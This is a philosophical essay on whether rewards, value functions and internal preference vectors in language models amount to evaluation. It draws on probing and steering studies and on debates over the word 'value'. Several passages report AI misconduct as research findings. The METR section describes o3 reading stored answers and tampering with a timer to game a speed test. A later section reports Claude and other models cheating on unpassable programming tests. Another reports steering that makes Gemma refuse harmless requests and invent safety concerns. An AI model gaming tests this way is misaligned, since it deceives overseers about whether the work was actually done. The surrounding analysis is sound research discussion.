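| Blunt | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Soothing | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Many people would prefer the balanced reply, but no weighting of accuracy and kindness ranks it above both of the others. If accuracy gets more than half the weight, the blunt reply ranks first. If kindness does, the soothing one ranks first, and with equal weights all three tie. Scoring each reply by the lower of its two ratings puts the balanced reply first, and that score is still a single number. So the failure of weighted sums doesn't show that no single number could represent this preference.

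In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and three co-authors proposed that all the abilities that make up intelligence serve to maximise reward. They wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies that some aspects of intelligence require several separate rewards. One practical reason is that priorities change. If a system's owner decides that safety matters more, the system can reweight separate estimates for speed and safety, but it can't recover them from a combined estimate.

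A single score also leaves out the reasons for a judgment. Someone who thinks a reply is good on the whole can usually say that it was accurate but a little cold, whereas a blunt reply and a soothing one can both score 5. The score is therefore less informative than a person's judgment, but an evaluation doesn't have to include reasons. A wine critic who gives a wine 92 points has evaluated it even if she never explains why.

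### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number that a system receives. The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just a certain way of behaving. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes, the designer can then give +1 for each action that fits the behaviour and −1 for any other. Such a reward restates the instructions without explaining what is good about following them.

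Bowling and colleagues treat goals as preferences between histories and gambles on histories. They prove that a reward for each step and a discount that may vary from step to step can capture a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the first four in the 1940s to show when a single number can represent someone's preferences between gambles.

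| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is preferred |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
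| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by the discount for that step |

The last axiom excludes some ordinary goals. Suppose a waiter should serve fish to one of two tables and meat to the other, in either order. After serving fish, he should prefer to serve meat, and after serving meat, he should prefer to serve fish. Changing the first dish therefore reverses his preference about the second, which the axiom doesn't allow.

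We can also show directly that no set of rewards for each table and dish will work. Let f₁ and m₁ be the rewards for fish and meat at the first table, and f₂ and m₂ those at the second. Both mixed orders have to earn more than both matching ones. The mixed orders earn f₁ + m₂ and m₁ + f₂, and the matching orders earn f₁ + f₂ and m₁ + m₂. Each pair adds up to the same total, so the mixed orders can't both earn more than the matching ones.

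This example has the same structure as one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). A *Markov reward* depends only on the most recent step. The paper considers three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of steps. For each, it proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. The waiter's problem goes away if the description of his current state includes the last dish he served. The problem is therefore about memory, and it doesn't show that value has more than one dimension.

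Goals that combine a target with a limit are harder to express as a single number. For example, a taxi company might want the fastest routes whose average safety rating is at least 0.

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | +1 |

The company prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But suppose it has to use C for half of its trips. Combining A with C gives an average speed of 0.5, while combining B with C gives an average speed of 2.5 and an average safety of exactly 0. Both combinations are within the limit, so the company prefers the faster one, which includes B. This violates independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such objectives don't always count as goals in their sense. One could equally conclude that their sense is too narrow, since companies and governments often set limits like this. Still, it seems odd that very safe trips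 on one route should make dangerous trips on another acceptable.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds *modal* tasks, which concern what a system could do as well as what it does. For example, someone may want a robot to explore a building while always being able to return to the entrance. People often value having an option even if they never use it, and a reward for what actually happens may not capture this.

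These results concern which goals a reward can express and do not settle whether it represents anything as good. Preferences could satisfy all five axioms and still be cruel or pointless. For example, someone who always prefers to have more radios switched on could satisfy them.

### Options on a par

Completeness is the axiom that philosophers of value have most reason to question. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) contrast it with the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that are hard to compare, such as happiness and justice. Chang notes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball; it has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Similarly, raters who choose the "better" of two responses may be answering different questions if nobody tells them what the response should be better for.

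Chang also argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options *on a par*. Suppose a woman asks whether her first novel is ready for publishers, and it isn't. One reply is frank and useful, and the other is gentle and encouraging. You may think neither is better. Correcting a misplaced comma in the frank reply makes it slightly better, but it still doesn't seem better than the gentle one. If the two replies had been equally good, any improvement to one should have put it ahead.

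Single scores can't reproduce this pattern. If the frank and gentle replies have different scores, one of them ranks higher. If they have the same score, raising the frank reply's score by any amount puts it ahead. A Bradley–Terry model can give the two replies equal scores when raters split evenly, but the split could mean that every rater was undecided or that half strongly preferred one reply and half strongly preferred the other.

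We don't have to accept that parity exists. Perhaps one reply is slightly better and we can't tell which, or perhaps "better" is too vague to settle the case. Those who do accept parity can drop completeness, as the economist Robert Aumann did in 1962, according to Bowling and colleagues. They could, for instance, call one reply better only if it comes out ahead under every reasonable way of weighing frankness against gentleness. When a reward model outputs a range of scores, the range usually represents disagreement among raters or uncertainty about them. That is different from parity, because a single well-informed person can find two replies on a par.

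Parity causes no trouble if the score is a forecast of raters' choices. Raters have to choose something, and 50 percent of them may choose the frank reply even if neither reply is better. A system can also act on a single number when two options are on a par. A student who can't decide between law and music may enrol in law without concluding that law is the better career. Similarly, a program can send the reply with the higher score, but then the difference between the scores represents which reply to send, not which is better.

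### Value without the concept of value

Some evaluation in people and animals may resemble a single number much more closely than a considered judgment does. Carruthers thinks pleasant and unpleasant feelings represent adaptive value as *analogue magnitudes*. An analogue magnitude represents how much of something there is by its own size or strength, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer represents temperature.

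Carruthers compares valence with our sense of number. People and many animals can see that one flock of birds is larger than another without counting or having a concept of number. Similarly, an animal could have an impression that one thing is better than another without having a concept of goodness. If so, a network's numbers could represent value even if the network lacks that concept.

On this account, things as different as food, danger and other people's admiration also affect valence on a single scale. Someone deciding how to spend an evening imagines the options, feels better or worse about each, and usually picks the one with the highest overall valence, unless it conflicts with a goal she already has. This supports the view that a single number can be enough for many everyday choices. It doesn't show that every pair of options has a correct ranking, since people can compare things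 on a common scale even when the comparison leaves something out.

The comparison with number suggests another explanation of the two replies to the novelist. Two flocks of about fifty birds can look equally large, and adding one bird to either makes no visible difference. If our sense of value is similarly imprecise, a small improvement could fail to break a tie in the same way. Counting the birds would show that one flock is larger, but Chang claims that in some comparisons of value there is nothing further to find out.

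The brain networks for positive and negative valence are largely distinct, and Carruthers takes them to form two scales that can be compared and traded off, rather than a single scale with a midpoint. On this view, good and bad have different signals, so an animal can tell them apart without finding a zero on a single scale. A Bradley–Terry score has no such separate signals. An engineer could build a reward model with separate outputs for merits and faults, but if she trained only their difference on comparisons, she could add a constant to one output for every response without affecting the loss.

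Valence also attaches to particular things. In an example Barlassina raises against evaluativism, a crowd applauds a general and a saint. Both feel proud of what they have done, but the saint is also mortified, because he thinks a servant of God should be humble. Carruthers replies that the saint's achievement seems good to him while his pride in it seems bad. A single score for the saint's whole situation might fall near the middle and hide both reactions. A score can have a definite object, such as one response to one prompt, but it doesn't separate what is good about that object from what is bad.

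On Carruthers's view, valence represents value because decisions and learning rely on the information it carries. Valence also leads people to judge things good or bad, as when someone thinks of chocolate cake and judges that eating it would be good. A magnitude by itself has none of these connections. A 76-centimetre column of mercury represents air pressure in a barometer but would represent temperature in a very tall thermometer.

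## Evidence of evaluation inside language models

A language model could finish training with evaluations of its own even if the rewards used to train it weren't evaluations. Similarly, a child who practises the piano for sweets may come to love music, although a sweet doesn't represent music as good. Researchers have looked for a language model's evaluations in its *activations*, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes text.

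### A vector that predicts choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered a model two tasks at a time and let it choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers calculated a utility for each task from the model's choices, much as Bradley–Terry training turns raters' choices into scores. Gemma's utilities were high for comic stories, for example, and low for advice on bribing employees. Like a reward model's scores, these utilities have no natural zero.

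The team then gave the model each task on its own, with nothing to compare it with, and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt. They used these to fit a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

estimated utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, called the *preference vector*, and b is a constant. If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and a constant of 0.1, the estimate would be 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. Gemma has 5,376 activations per token at each layer.

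On new tasks, the estimates correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When the team left a whole topic out of the fitting and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

A probe could do well on such tests by detecting a text's topic rather than the model's evaluation of it. For example, if the model has high utilities for mathematics problems, the probe could simply detect mathematics. To check for this, the team fitted another probe to the output of a text encoder, a network that summarises what a text is about. This probe predicted both models' utilities less well than the original probes did, especially on topics left out of the fitting.

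Gilg and colleagues call an internal state an *evaluative representation* if it predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, changes when the model's preferences change, and influences the model's choices. The correlations are evidence only that a state predicts preferences, so the team had to intervene to test the other two conditions.

### Changing what the model prefers

If you tell one of these models that it adores cheese, it chooses tasks about cheese more often, and the probe's estimates for those tasks rise too. Across many such prompts, the two changes correlated at 0.95. In a harder test, the model was told that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt did not determine how to weigh the two preferences, but the estimates still correlated with the choices at 0.88.

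The team also gave the models ten-sentence biographies and changed only one sentence in each, for example so that its subject found talks about AI painfully dull instead of fascinating. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the probe ranked the task that matched the changed sentence first out of 50.

One test used a villain called Damien Kross, who enjoys other people's suffering. The team paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless task on the same topic, and gave Gemma each task with a completed response. The table gives the average estimate for the harmful tasks minus the average for the harmless ones.

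| | Ordinary assistant | Villain |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

When Gemma plays the villain, the preference vector ranks the harmful tasks higher, while the encoder's probe, given the same conversations, still ranks them lower. A persona that claims to have an inner life but isn't cruel narrows the gap without reversing it, so playing just any character doesn't cause the reversal.

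The contrast with the encoder is weaker than it looks, because the villain's prompt also removed about two-thirds of the encoder's gap. A prompt that ordered the model to lie reversed the encoder's ranking of true and false statements. The reversal for harmful tasks appeared only on Gemma, and only after a completed response. On Qwen the gap shrank towards zero but did not reverse. The cheese and biography tests worked on both models, so they are probably the better evidence that the vector follows preferences.

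### Changing what the model chooses

*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs. In the example with two activations, adding the weights 0.5 and 0.3 changes the activations to 2.5 and −0.7 and raises the estimated utility from 0.8 to 1.14.

Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to Gemma's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. When the vector was scaled to 6 percent of the activations' typical size, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99 percent of the time, and it chose that task about 1 percent of the time when the signs were reversed. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

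The vector affected whether Gemma complied with requests, as well as which tasks it chose. Steering towards it raised the share of harmful requests that Gemma carried out from 0 to 65 percent. Steering away from it made Gemma refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns.

But a probe can predict choices well without giving much control over them. Although the probe's predictions were more accurate on Qwen, steering shifted choices there by only about 6 percentage points in a small pilot, so only Gemma meets all three of the team's criteria.

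Even in Gemma, the vector may not normally have much effect. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98 to 99 percent of Gemma's choices stayed the same, and removing a random direction changed more choices than removing the vector did. Steering may therefore show what the vector can do rather than what it usually does. The researchers suggest that Gemma's choices depend on many directions at once, and they claim only to have found one evaluative representation among possibly several.

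To help locate where Gemma makes its choice, the team ran each pair of tasks in the reverse order and copied the activations at the end of that prompt into the original run. Copying any one of layers 28 to 34 made Gemma switch tasks more than half the time, while copying a layer before about layer 25 had little effect. Steering works best in layers 17 to 26, so it seems to act before Gemma has settled on a task. This fits Butlin's tentative condition that an evaluation should feed into further processing, a condition that the outputs of a deep Q-network did not meet.

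### "Good", "true" and "yes"

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones. When the team asked the models to say true and false statements about common knowledge, the average estimates for the two groups were about 1.9 standard deviations apart on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. The vector could represent truth, or it could reflect an honest assistant's preference for not saying false things. When a prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the false statements got the higher estimates. The prompt didn't change which statements were true, so the vector seems to follow what the liar would want to say.

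In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a similar overlap with a different method. They asked a Qwen model whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The direction along which the model's activations varied most accounted for 26 percent of the variation, and the activations' positions along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's decisions.

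The same direction had a correlation of 0.96 with the one for judging whether words are positive or negative, and 0.995 with the one for judging claims such as "a comes before b". Lu and colleagues conclude that the model represents what is good and what is true on a shared dimension, which they call the *Valence-Assent Axis*. They found such an axis in all eight models they tested.

Steering along this axis changed the models' reasoning as well as their answers. When the Qwen model was steered towards agreeing that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that *i* comes before *h*. When asked about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences if steered towards "no" and how closely they are related if steered towards "yes".

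These results fit a simpler interpretation, that the axis represents "yes" rather than "good". Supporting a policy, calling a word positive and calling a claim right are all ways of answering favourably. In the smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than the correct answers, as we would expect if it represents the model's verdict. Steering shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana", so the axis isn't a general preference for one option over another. This still fits the simpler interpretation, because "correct" is also a way of saying yes.

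The team fitted the preference vector to activations from single tasks that didn't ask for a verdict, so it can't be only a "yes" of this kind or simply mean "choose this one rather than that one". It could still mean "do this", as imperativists say of pleasure. But strong steering towards the vector sometimes made Gemma turn down work as beneath it, which would be odd if the vector were a command to do whatever the user had asked.

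### In whose eyes?

Another possibility is that the vector represents what suits the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues argue against one version of this idea, that the vector merely makes the model follow its persona prompt. Steering with the vector can make the villain choose helpful tasks, even though his prompt describes him as disgusted by them. It also changes the choices of the ordinary assistant, which has no persona prompt.

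A subtler version still stands. A novelist can use what she knows about her villain's tastes to write what he does next without thinking his plans are good. Her thought only describes what he would like. Steering Gemma might be like persuading her that the villain likes helping with homework. On this reading, "the assistant would like this" is no more evaluative than "raters would prefer this".

A reward model can be wrong about raters because their preferences do not depend on what it computes. The assistant, however, is a character that exists only through what the language model writes. If the model represents a task as one the assistant would like, and this makes the assistant choose it, hardly anything else could make the representation wrong. The representation works for the assistant roughly as a preference does for a person. Gilg and colleagues suggest that personas are more likely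 than the models behind them to be beings for whom things can go well or badly, partly because this seems to require consistent preferences.

Evidence that a model prefers a task doesn't yet show that it represents the task as good. Gemma presumably has the information that bribery hurts people whichever character it plays, so the vector doesn't track harm. A defender of the guise of the good can treat the villain like the psychopath and say that the vector represents tasks as good from the point of view of whoever is choosing. Döring and Eker could accept all these experiments and reply that the villain wants to do harm without representing it as good. The team's three criteria all concern preferences, so meeting them can't settle that dispute.

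### Emotion concepts

A preference looks more like an evaluation if it depends on states that respond to what is good or bad about a situation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, Claude wrote short stories about characters who felt the emotion, without naming it. The team averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which gave a vector for each one, such as "blissful" or "hostile".

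They then had Claude choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Ratings correlated at 0.71 with how strongly the "blissful" vector was active and at −0.74 with how strongly the "hostile" vector was. Adding the "blissful" vector to Claude's activations on the words for an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

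In another test, a cheerful user says that he has taken Tylenol, his pain is gone and he would like some more. When the team raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user still said he felt great. The vector was responding to the danger rather than the tone of the message. Gregory's traveller shows this sort of sensitivity to reasons, which a reward model lacks if it wrongly gives a high score to a reassuring answer about medicines.

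The vectors that are active for the assistant are also active for the user's emotions and those of fictional characters, and they mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that emotions in animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas the vectors change what Claude writes without doing this. That is a reason not to call them emotions, but evaluation may not require such reorganisation. A more serious difficulty is that a model needs to represent danger and delight to predict what people will write, whether or not it regards anything as good or bad.

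### Reward training or the modelling of characters

Butlin, who supervised Gilg's study, says in his slides that its results appear to come more from modelling personas than from reinforcement learning. A paragraph of instructions to play a villain reversed Gemma's preferences without any new rewards, which supports this view.

Anthropic's results suggest the same. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude largely inherited its emotion vectors from *pretraining*, in which a model only learns to predict text. They also found that Claude's preferences among the 64 activities were similar before and after the later stages of training, except that the finished model liked the misaligned and unsafe ones less. Lu and colleagues likewise think that their axis probably emerges in pretraining and that human feedback may refine it, but they didn't test any models at the pretraining stage.

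The best evidence on the other side comes from Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They had models write passages about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then ran the same text through the model again, adding a vector for pleasant or unpleasant states while it processed the passages about one of the zones. They switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. The text was identical in every condition, so only the model's stored record of its earlier processing could make a difference. The more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured the steered zone.

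The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and when Berg and Kaiser asked the models to predict the choice of someone who had never visited either zone. The models therefore seem to have treated one zone as a better place for anyone, which is closer to representing the zone as good than just recording their own states would be.

Berg and Kaiser repeated the test on successive versions of OLMo-2-32B. The effect was nearly absent after pretraining and still small after the model had learned to imitate example answers. It emerged mainly during *direct preference optimisation*, which uses human comparisons to make preferred responses more probable than rejected ones, without a separate reward model. So training on preferences seems to contribute to the effect even when no component outputs a reward or a value.

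These findings are compatible if pretraining gives a model representations of what people find good and bad, and later training connects them more closely to the model's own choices. But the connection varies between models. Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect in Gemma-3-27B, even though Gilg and colleagues could easily steer that model. Later training can also produce preferences that an existing vector doesn't predict. After Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen on examples of sadistic behaviour, the vector from the ordinary assistant was almost useless for predicting the retrained model's preferences, with a correlation of −0.10.

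### Cheating that the model disowns

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes a model that had learned to cheat for reward but apparently didn't approve of cheating. One task asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program found the correct answer where the scoring system had stored it, and interfered with the timer so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. If reward made a model represent the rewarded conduct as good, o3 ought to have approved of the cheating.

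Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on another task. o3 also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said the work would help scientists with real-world research. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, and interprets the cheating as behavior learned in training, where it had been rewarded. This fits Turner's argument that reward strengthens behavior but doesn't measure how good it is.

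o3's answers don't prove that it judged its conduct to be bad, because it could recognise that the user didn't intend something without thinking it bad to do. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. But METR reports that models can explain why such behaviour is undesirable and say that they would never do it. If these statements express their evaluation of cheating, that evaluation has surprisingly little influence on what they do.

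Studies of models' activations suggest that representations of emotions may influence models' behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks whose tests it couldn't pass honestly. In one run they examined closely, the activation vector for "desperate" became more active as Claude's attempts failed and less active once a cheat had passed the tests. Across seven tasks, Claude cheated about 5 percent of the time when the researchers steered it strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time when they steered it strongly towards it.

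In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories, none involving cheating, to find a direction for a task going badly. On difficult or impossible programming tasks, activity along this direction rose in three models over the turns before they cheated. Subtracting a moderate amount of it made a Qwen model cheat less. Subtracting more made the model treat failed tests as passed, which suggests that the direction carries information about how the work is going. In GPT-OSS, another of the three models, the direction distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure.

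So the state that precedes cheating seems to represent the task as going badly, rather than cheating as good. In the Claude run, passing the tests by cheating was enough to relieve that state, and it is also enough to earn the reward when a program scores only the test results.

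## The word "value" and the claims built on it

When a model learns to cheat on programming tests, it is natural to say that training has given it the wrong values. An engineer might also say that cheating has a high value, meaning only that it leads to a lot of reward. That could be true even if the model had no commitments of any kind.

In mathematics, the value of a function is whatever the function gives for a particular input. The value of x² at 3 is 9, which doesn't imply that 9 is worth having. In the 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman developed *dynamic programming*, which solves problems with many steps by working out the best total still obtainable from each situation. The function that gives this total is now called the value function, or sometimes the "optimal return function". The more common name may have led more people to ask whether such functions value anything.

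Sutton and Barto kept the word "value" in their textbook and explained it as how good a state is for the agent. Neuroscientists also took up the theory. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, dates the connection to the mid-1990s, when researchers found that temporal-difference learning closely approximates the firing of dopamine neurons. Economics also influenced the neuroscience of decision-making, where Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, describes value as a single number for the "subjective goodness or badness" of an option. In imaging studies, activity in certain brain regions rises with the expected value of food, money and attractive faces, and predicts how people will trade such things off.

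A neuroscientist told the writer Annie Duke that "big-V values", the higher things we care about most, are only one input to the process the brain uses to compare options, which also lets people choose between cuddling a puppy and receiving $10. Scientific American's *To Make Better Choices, Understand How Your Brain Processes Values* doesn't mark this difference in its title, where "values" refers to the brain's estimates of which option will be most rewarding. In AI research, "value alignment" is the attempt to make systems act in accordance with human values, which usually means things like honesty and fairness.

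### Four meanings

Suppose a video app uses reinforcement learning to choose what to show next. The reward is 1 for each minute a user watches, with no discounting of future rewards. The app's value function outputs 42 for a user called Ines.

| What "value" can mean | In the example |
|---|---|
| A number | 42 |
| Expected return | Ines will watch for about 42 more minutes |
| What someone cares about | Ines wants more followers than her sister has |
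| What is worth caring about | Perhaps her sister |

If the engineers count seconds instead of minutes, the number becomes 2,520 but the forecast stays the same. If Ines stops caring about followers, the app may be just as likely to keep her watching. Psychologists sometimes reserve "values" for more elevated concerns than hers. *The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) uses "ultimate values" to mean abstract rules or goals that apply across contexts and define the utmost purposes of existence. But people can devote their lives to something that isn't worth it, so even an ultimate value in this sense may not be worth caring about.

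### From having values to holding things good

Here is an argument that somebody might build on the word:

1. Reinforcement learning gives a system values.
2. A system's values are what it holds good.
3. So reinforcement learning gives a system things that it holds good.

This is an *equivocation*, an argument that looks valid only because a word changes its meaning partway through. Reinforcement learning uncontroversially gives some systems estimates of return, but these aren't automatically what a system holds good, as shown by the program that gives traffic jams a high value. If "values" means what the system cares about, the second line is plausible, but the first assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. The same reasoning would show that savings accounts care about things, because they have interest, and whoever has an interest in something cares about it.

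The verb "value" is also ambiguous. It can mean putting a number on something or regarding it as good. An estate agent who values a house at £400,000 may be doing only the first. AlphaGo's value network puts a number on each position, but that alone doesn't show that it regards winning as good.

The conclusion could still be true. One could repair the argument by adding the premise that a system regards an option as good if its estimate of return leads it to choose that option. Someone who accepts the attitude view might defend this premise. It would apply to a deep Q-network, which uses its estimates to choose actions, but not to a critic that only helps train another network.

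### "It is only a number"

Numbers can encode a symphony or represent a place on a map, so a value estimate could be an evaluation even though it is a number. A sceptic who denies this because the estimate is "only a number" makes the opposite mistake. If that phrase means "a number that doesn't represent anything as good", the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

The definition of a value function doesn't mention goodness, and we shouldn't read goodness into it. Value estimates could still be evaluations, because a technical definition can pick out something we already know under an ordinary name. The formula H₂O describes what is in rivers, even though it doesn't mention rivers. But sometimes the technical and ordinary meanings of a word differ. In physics, for example, someone who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it. We have to compare what value estimates do with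 what evaluations do to find out which kind of case this is.

### Sotala's definition of human values

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) distinguishes value "in the reinforcement learning sense" from the "human value" sense, then tries to link the two by argument. It proposes that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function through positive or negative feelings.

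Sotala starts from the problems with treating values as preferences. In one experiment, children get the treats from whichever tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats instead of the one with two, even though they understand the rule. An economist who looked only at their choices would have to conclude they prefer fewer treats.

On Sotala's account, evolution gave us rewards for things that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. We learn which situations lead to those rewards and form concepts that group together situations with similar prospects. DeepMind's Atari-playing network did something like this when it played *Space Invaders*. Its internal representations of two screens could be close together if the screens had similar values, even if they looked different. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts of this kind, which we come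 to value for their own sake.

Feelings also behave somewhat like a value function. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but they want and like them when their bodies lack salt. Someone attacked on a street may become afraid of walking there. The fear can spread to whatever might lead to that situation, much as temporal-difference learning passes low values back to earlier states.

This argument doesn't rest on an equivocation, but it has a gap. A value function gives a situation a high value because of what that situation leads to. In Haas's example, grinding coffee beans has a high value because it leads to a cup of coffee, although the grinding itself isn't rewarding. Sotala needs to explain why we come to value honesty for its own sake but not grinding beans.

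The choice of feelings is also questionable. Neuroscientists distinguish *wanting* from *liking*, and an addict may crave a drug without enjoying it. If the value function is whatever guides choice, wanting seems to fit better. Sotala focuses on liking because the values that are truly important to us seem to involve it, and presents this as a preliminary conjecture. That may be a sensible way to decide which values an AI system should learn, but it relies partly on a view about what is worth caring about, and not only on facts about the value function.

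### Values and preferences in AI alignment

Christian and colleagues had reward models score every token in their vocabularies, and they describe such models as directly encoding human value judgments. This can mean simply that raters judged some responses better than others and the models learned from those judgments. It would be equivocating on "value" to conclude that the scores contain what people care about, since a rater who picks the shorter of two emails may just be in a hurry. Christian and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and Ouyang and colleagues avoid the problem by claiming to capture only a particular group's preferences.

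Many alignment papers are less explicit. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment to see how each understood values. Most left values undefined and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. Ahmed and colleagues warn that this can reduce complex, culturally dependent ideas to choices between two options. They also worry that people will have fewer ways to contest a model's values as developers replace human annotators with AI judges and synthetic data.

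The missing definitions don't prove that these papers equivocate. Suppose a team says it is working on value alignment and reports that people prefer its new model's answers 60 percent of the time. The team equivocates only if it then claims that the model has better values. The review found many papers from which a reader could easily draw that conclusion, but we can't tell from a count of missing definitions how many of the papers drew it themselves.

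Even before today's language models, the philosopher John Pollock complained in *Evaluative Cognition* that AI planning researchers generally assumed an agent could attach values to states of affairs, and tended not to explain where those values came from.

### Is the vagueness useful?

*Don't use the phrase "human values"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the phrase blurs the difference between what people prefer and what is morally good, leaves open which people count, and can hide an assumption that everyone would agree after enough thought. Nina Rimsky makes the related point that people who speak of "Human Values" usually don't mean to include Hitler's. Hitler was human and cared about things, so anyone who leaves his values out is selecting the values that seem worth having, and ought to explain how they chose them.

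A commenter on the essay defends the vagueness, saying that newcomers to AI safety tend to argue immediately about which values an AI should have, when the harder technical problem is how to give it any chosen aim reliably. A vague word lets them fill in whatever aim they like and work on that problem. The commenter also uses "values" as a placeholder for something in human psychology that isn't quite preference, morality or a goal, and that the commenter can't yet define.

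Placeholders can be useful in science. Biologists talked about genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of. "Values" is a harmless placeholder in "we don't know how to give an AI values reliably", which may be true whatever the values are, but not in "we should maximise human values", because whether we should depends on what they are. Another participant suggests "alignment target" for the technical discussion, and the commenter usually prefers that term too where it fits.

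### Valuation as one kind of process

Haas and Sripada give the best reasons for thinking that the word "value" marks a real similarity between brains and machines. Haas argues that the mind represents how things are and also continually assesses them as better or worse. She calls this assessment *valuation* and defines it as assigning reward and value to things, relative to a goal and a context. Valuation is a mechanism of the mind that doesn't depend on what a person consciously thinks. Its function is to select what to look at, remember and do.

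One piece of evidence comes from *binocular rivalry*, in which each eye sees a different image and people experience the two in alternation. They tend to see an image more if researchers have paired it with a reward, and less if they have paired it with a punishment. Haas concludes that the reward or punishment does more than give the brain extra information. A punished image can be as informative as a rewarded one, so the opposite effects look like the beginnings of what Butlin calls a stance for or against something. Haas also says that a significant number of cases in which the mind selects without any valuation would count against her thesis.

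She says in a note that valuation very likely plays a role in what we ordinarily call a person's values, but that her chapter is about the underlying process. That process can differ from a person's values, as when an ex-smoker's eyes still go to a packet of cigarettes long after she has decided that smoking has no place in her life.

Haas is less careful when she describes reward as a state's "intrinsic desirability". Mathematically, reward is just a number, and she herself notes that machine learning researchers use it to communicate what they want the system to achieve. So a high reward may show that the researcher finds a state desirable, but not that the system does.

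Sripada calls his broader theory *valuationism*. According to the University of Oslo's abstract of his talk *Human Agent Architecture Has a Valuationist Structure*, an agent always acts on the basis of value representations, which represent roughly the "goodness or badness" of its options. In his Amherst slides, Sripada describes value representations as predictions of future reward. These two descriptions differ on what makes a value representation correct.

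Sripada can connect them because, on his view, the reward function sets the standard for what matters to the agent. So an option that leads to more reward is better by the agent's own standard, though it may not be good by any other standard.

Sripada also distinguishes his claim from a weaker one in economics. An economist can assign numbers to a person's options if her choices follow a consistent pattern, whatever goes on in her head. Sripada claims that people have an internal quantity that represents how good or bad their options are and influences what they choose. He accepts that this could be false in some areas, where people might follow fixed rules or represent which option is better but not by how much.

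Some critics reply that many learning methods don't use such a quantity. A policy-gradient learner that has mastered rock-paper-scissors plays each move with probability one third. These probabilities aren't values, because adding 10 to the reward for every game raises the expected return from each move by 10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Sripada answers that the value was present during learning. The total reward from each round of practice determined how far the algorithm adjusted each probability, and it put rewards from different sources on a single scale. He concludes that all reinforcement learning uses value, though some methods use it only while the system learns.

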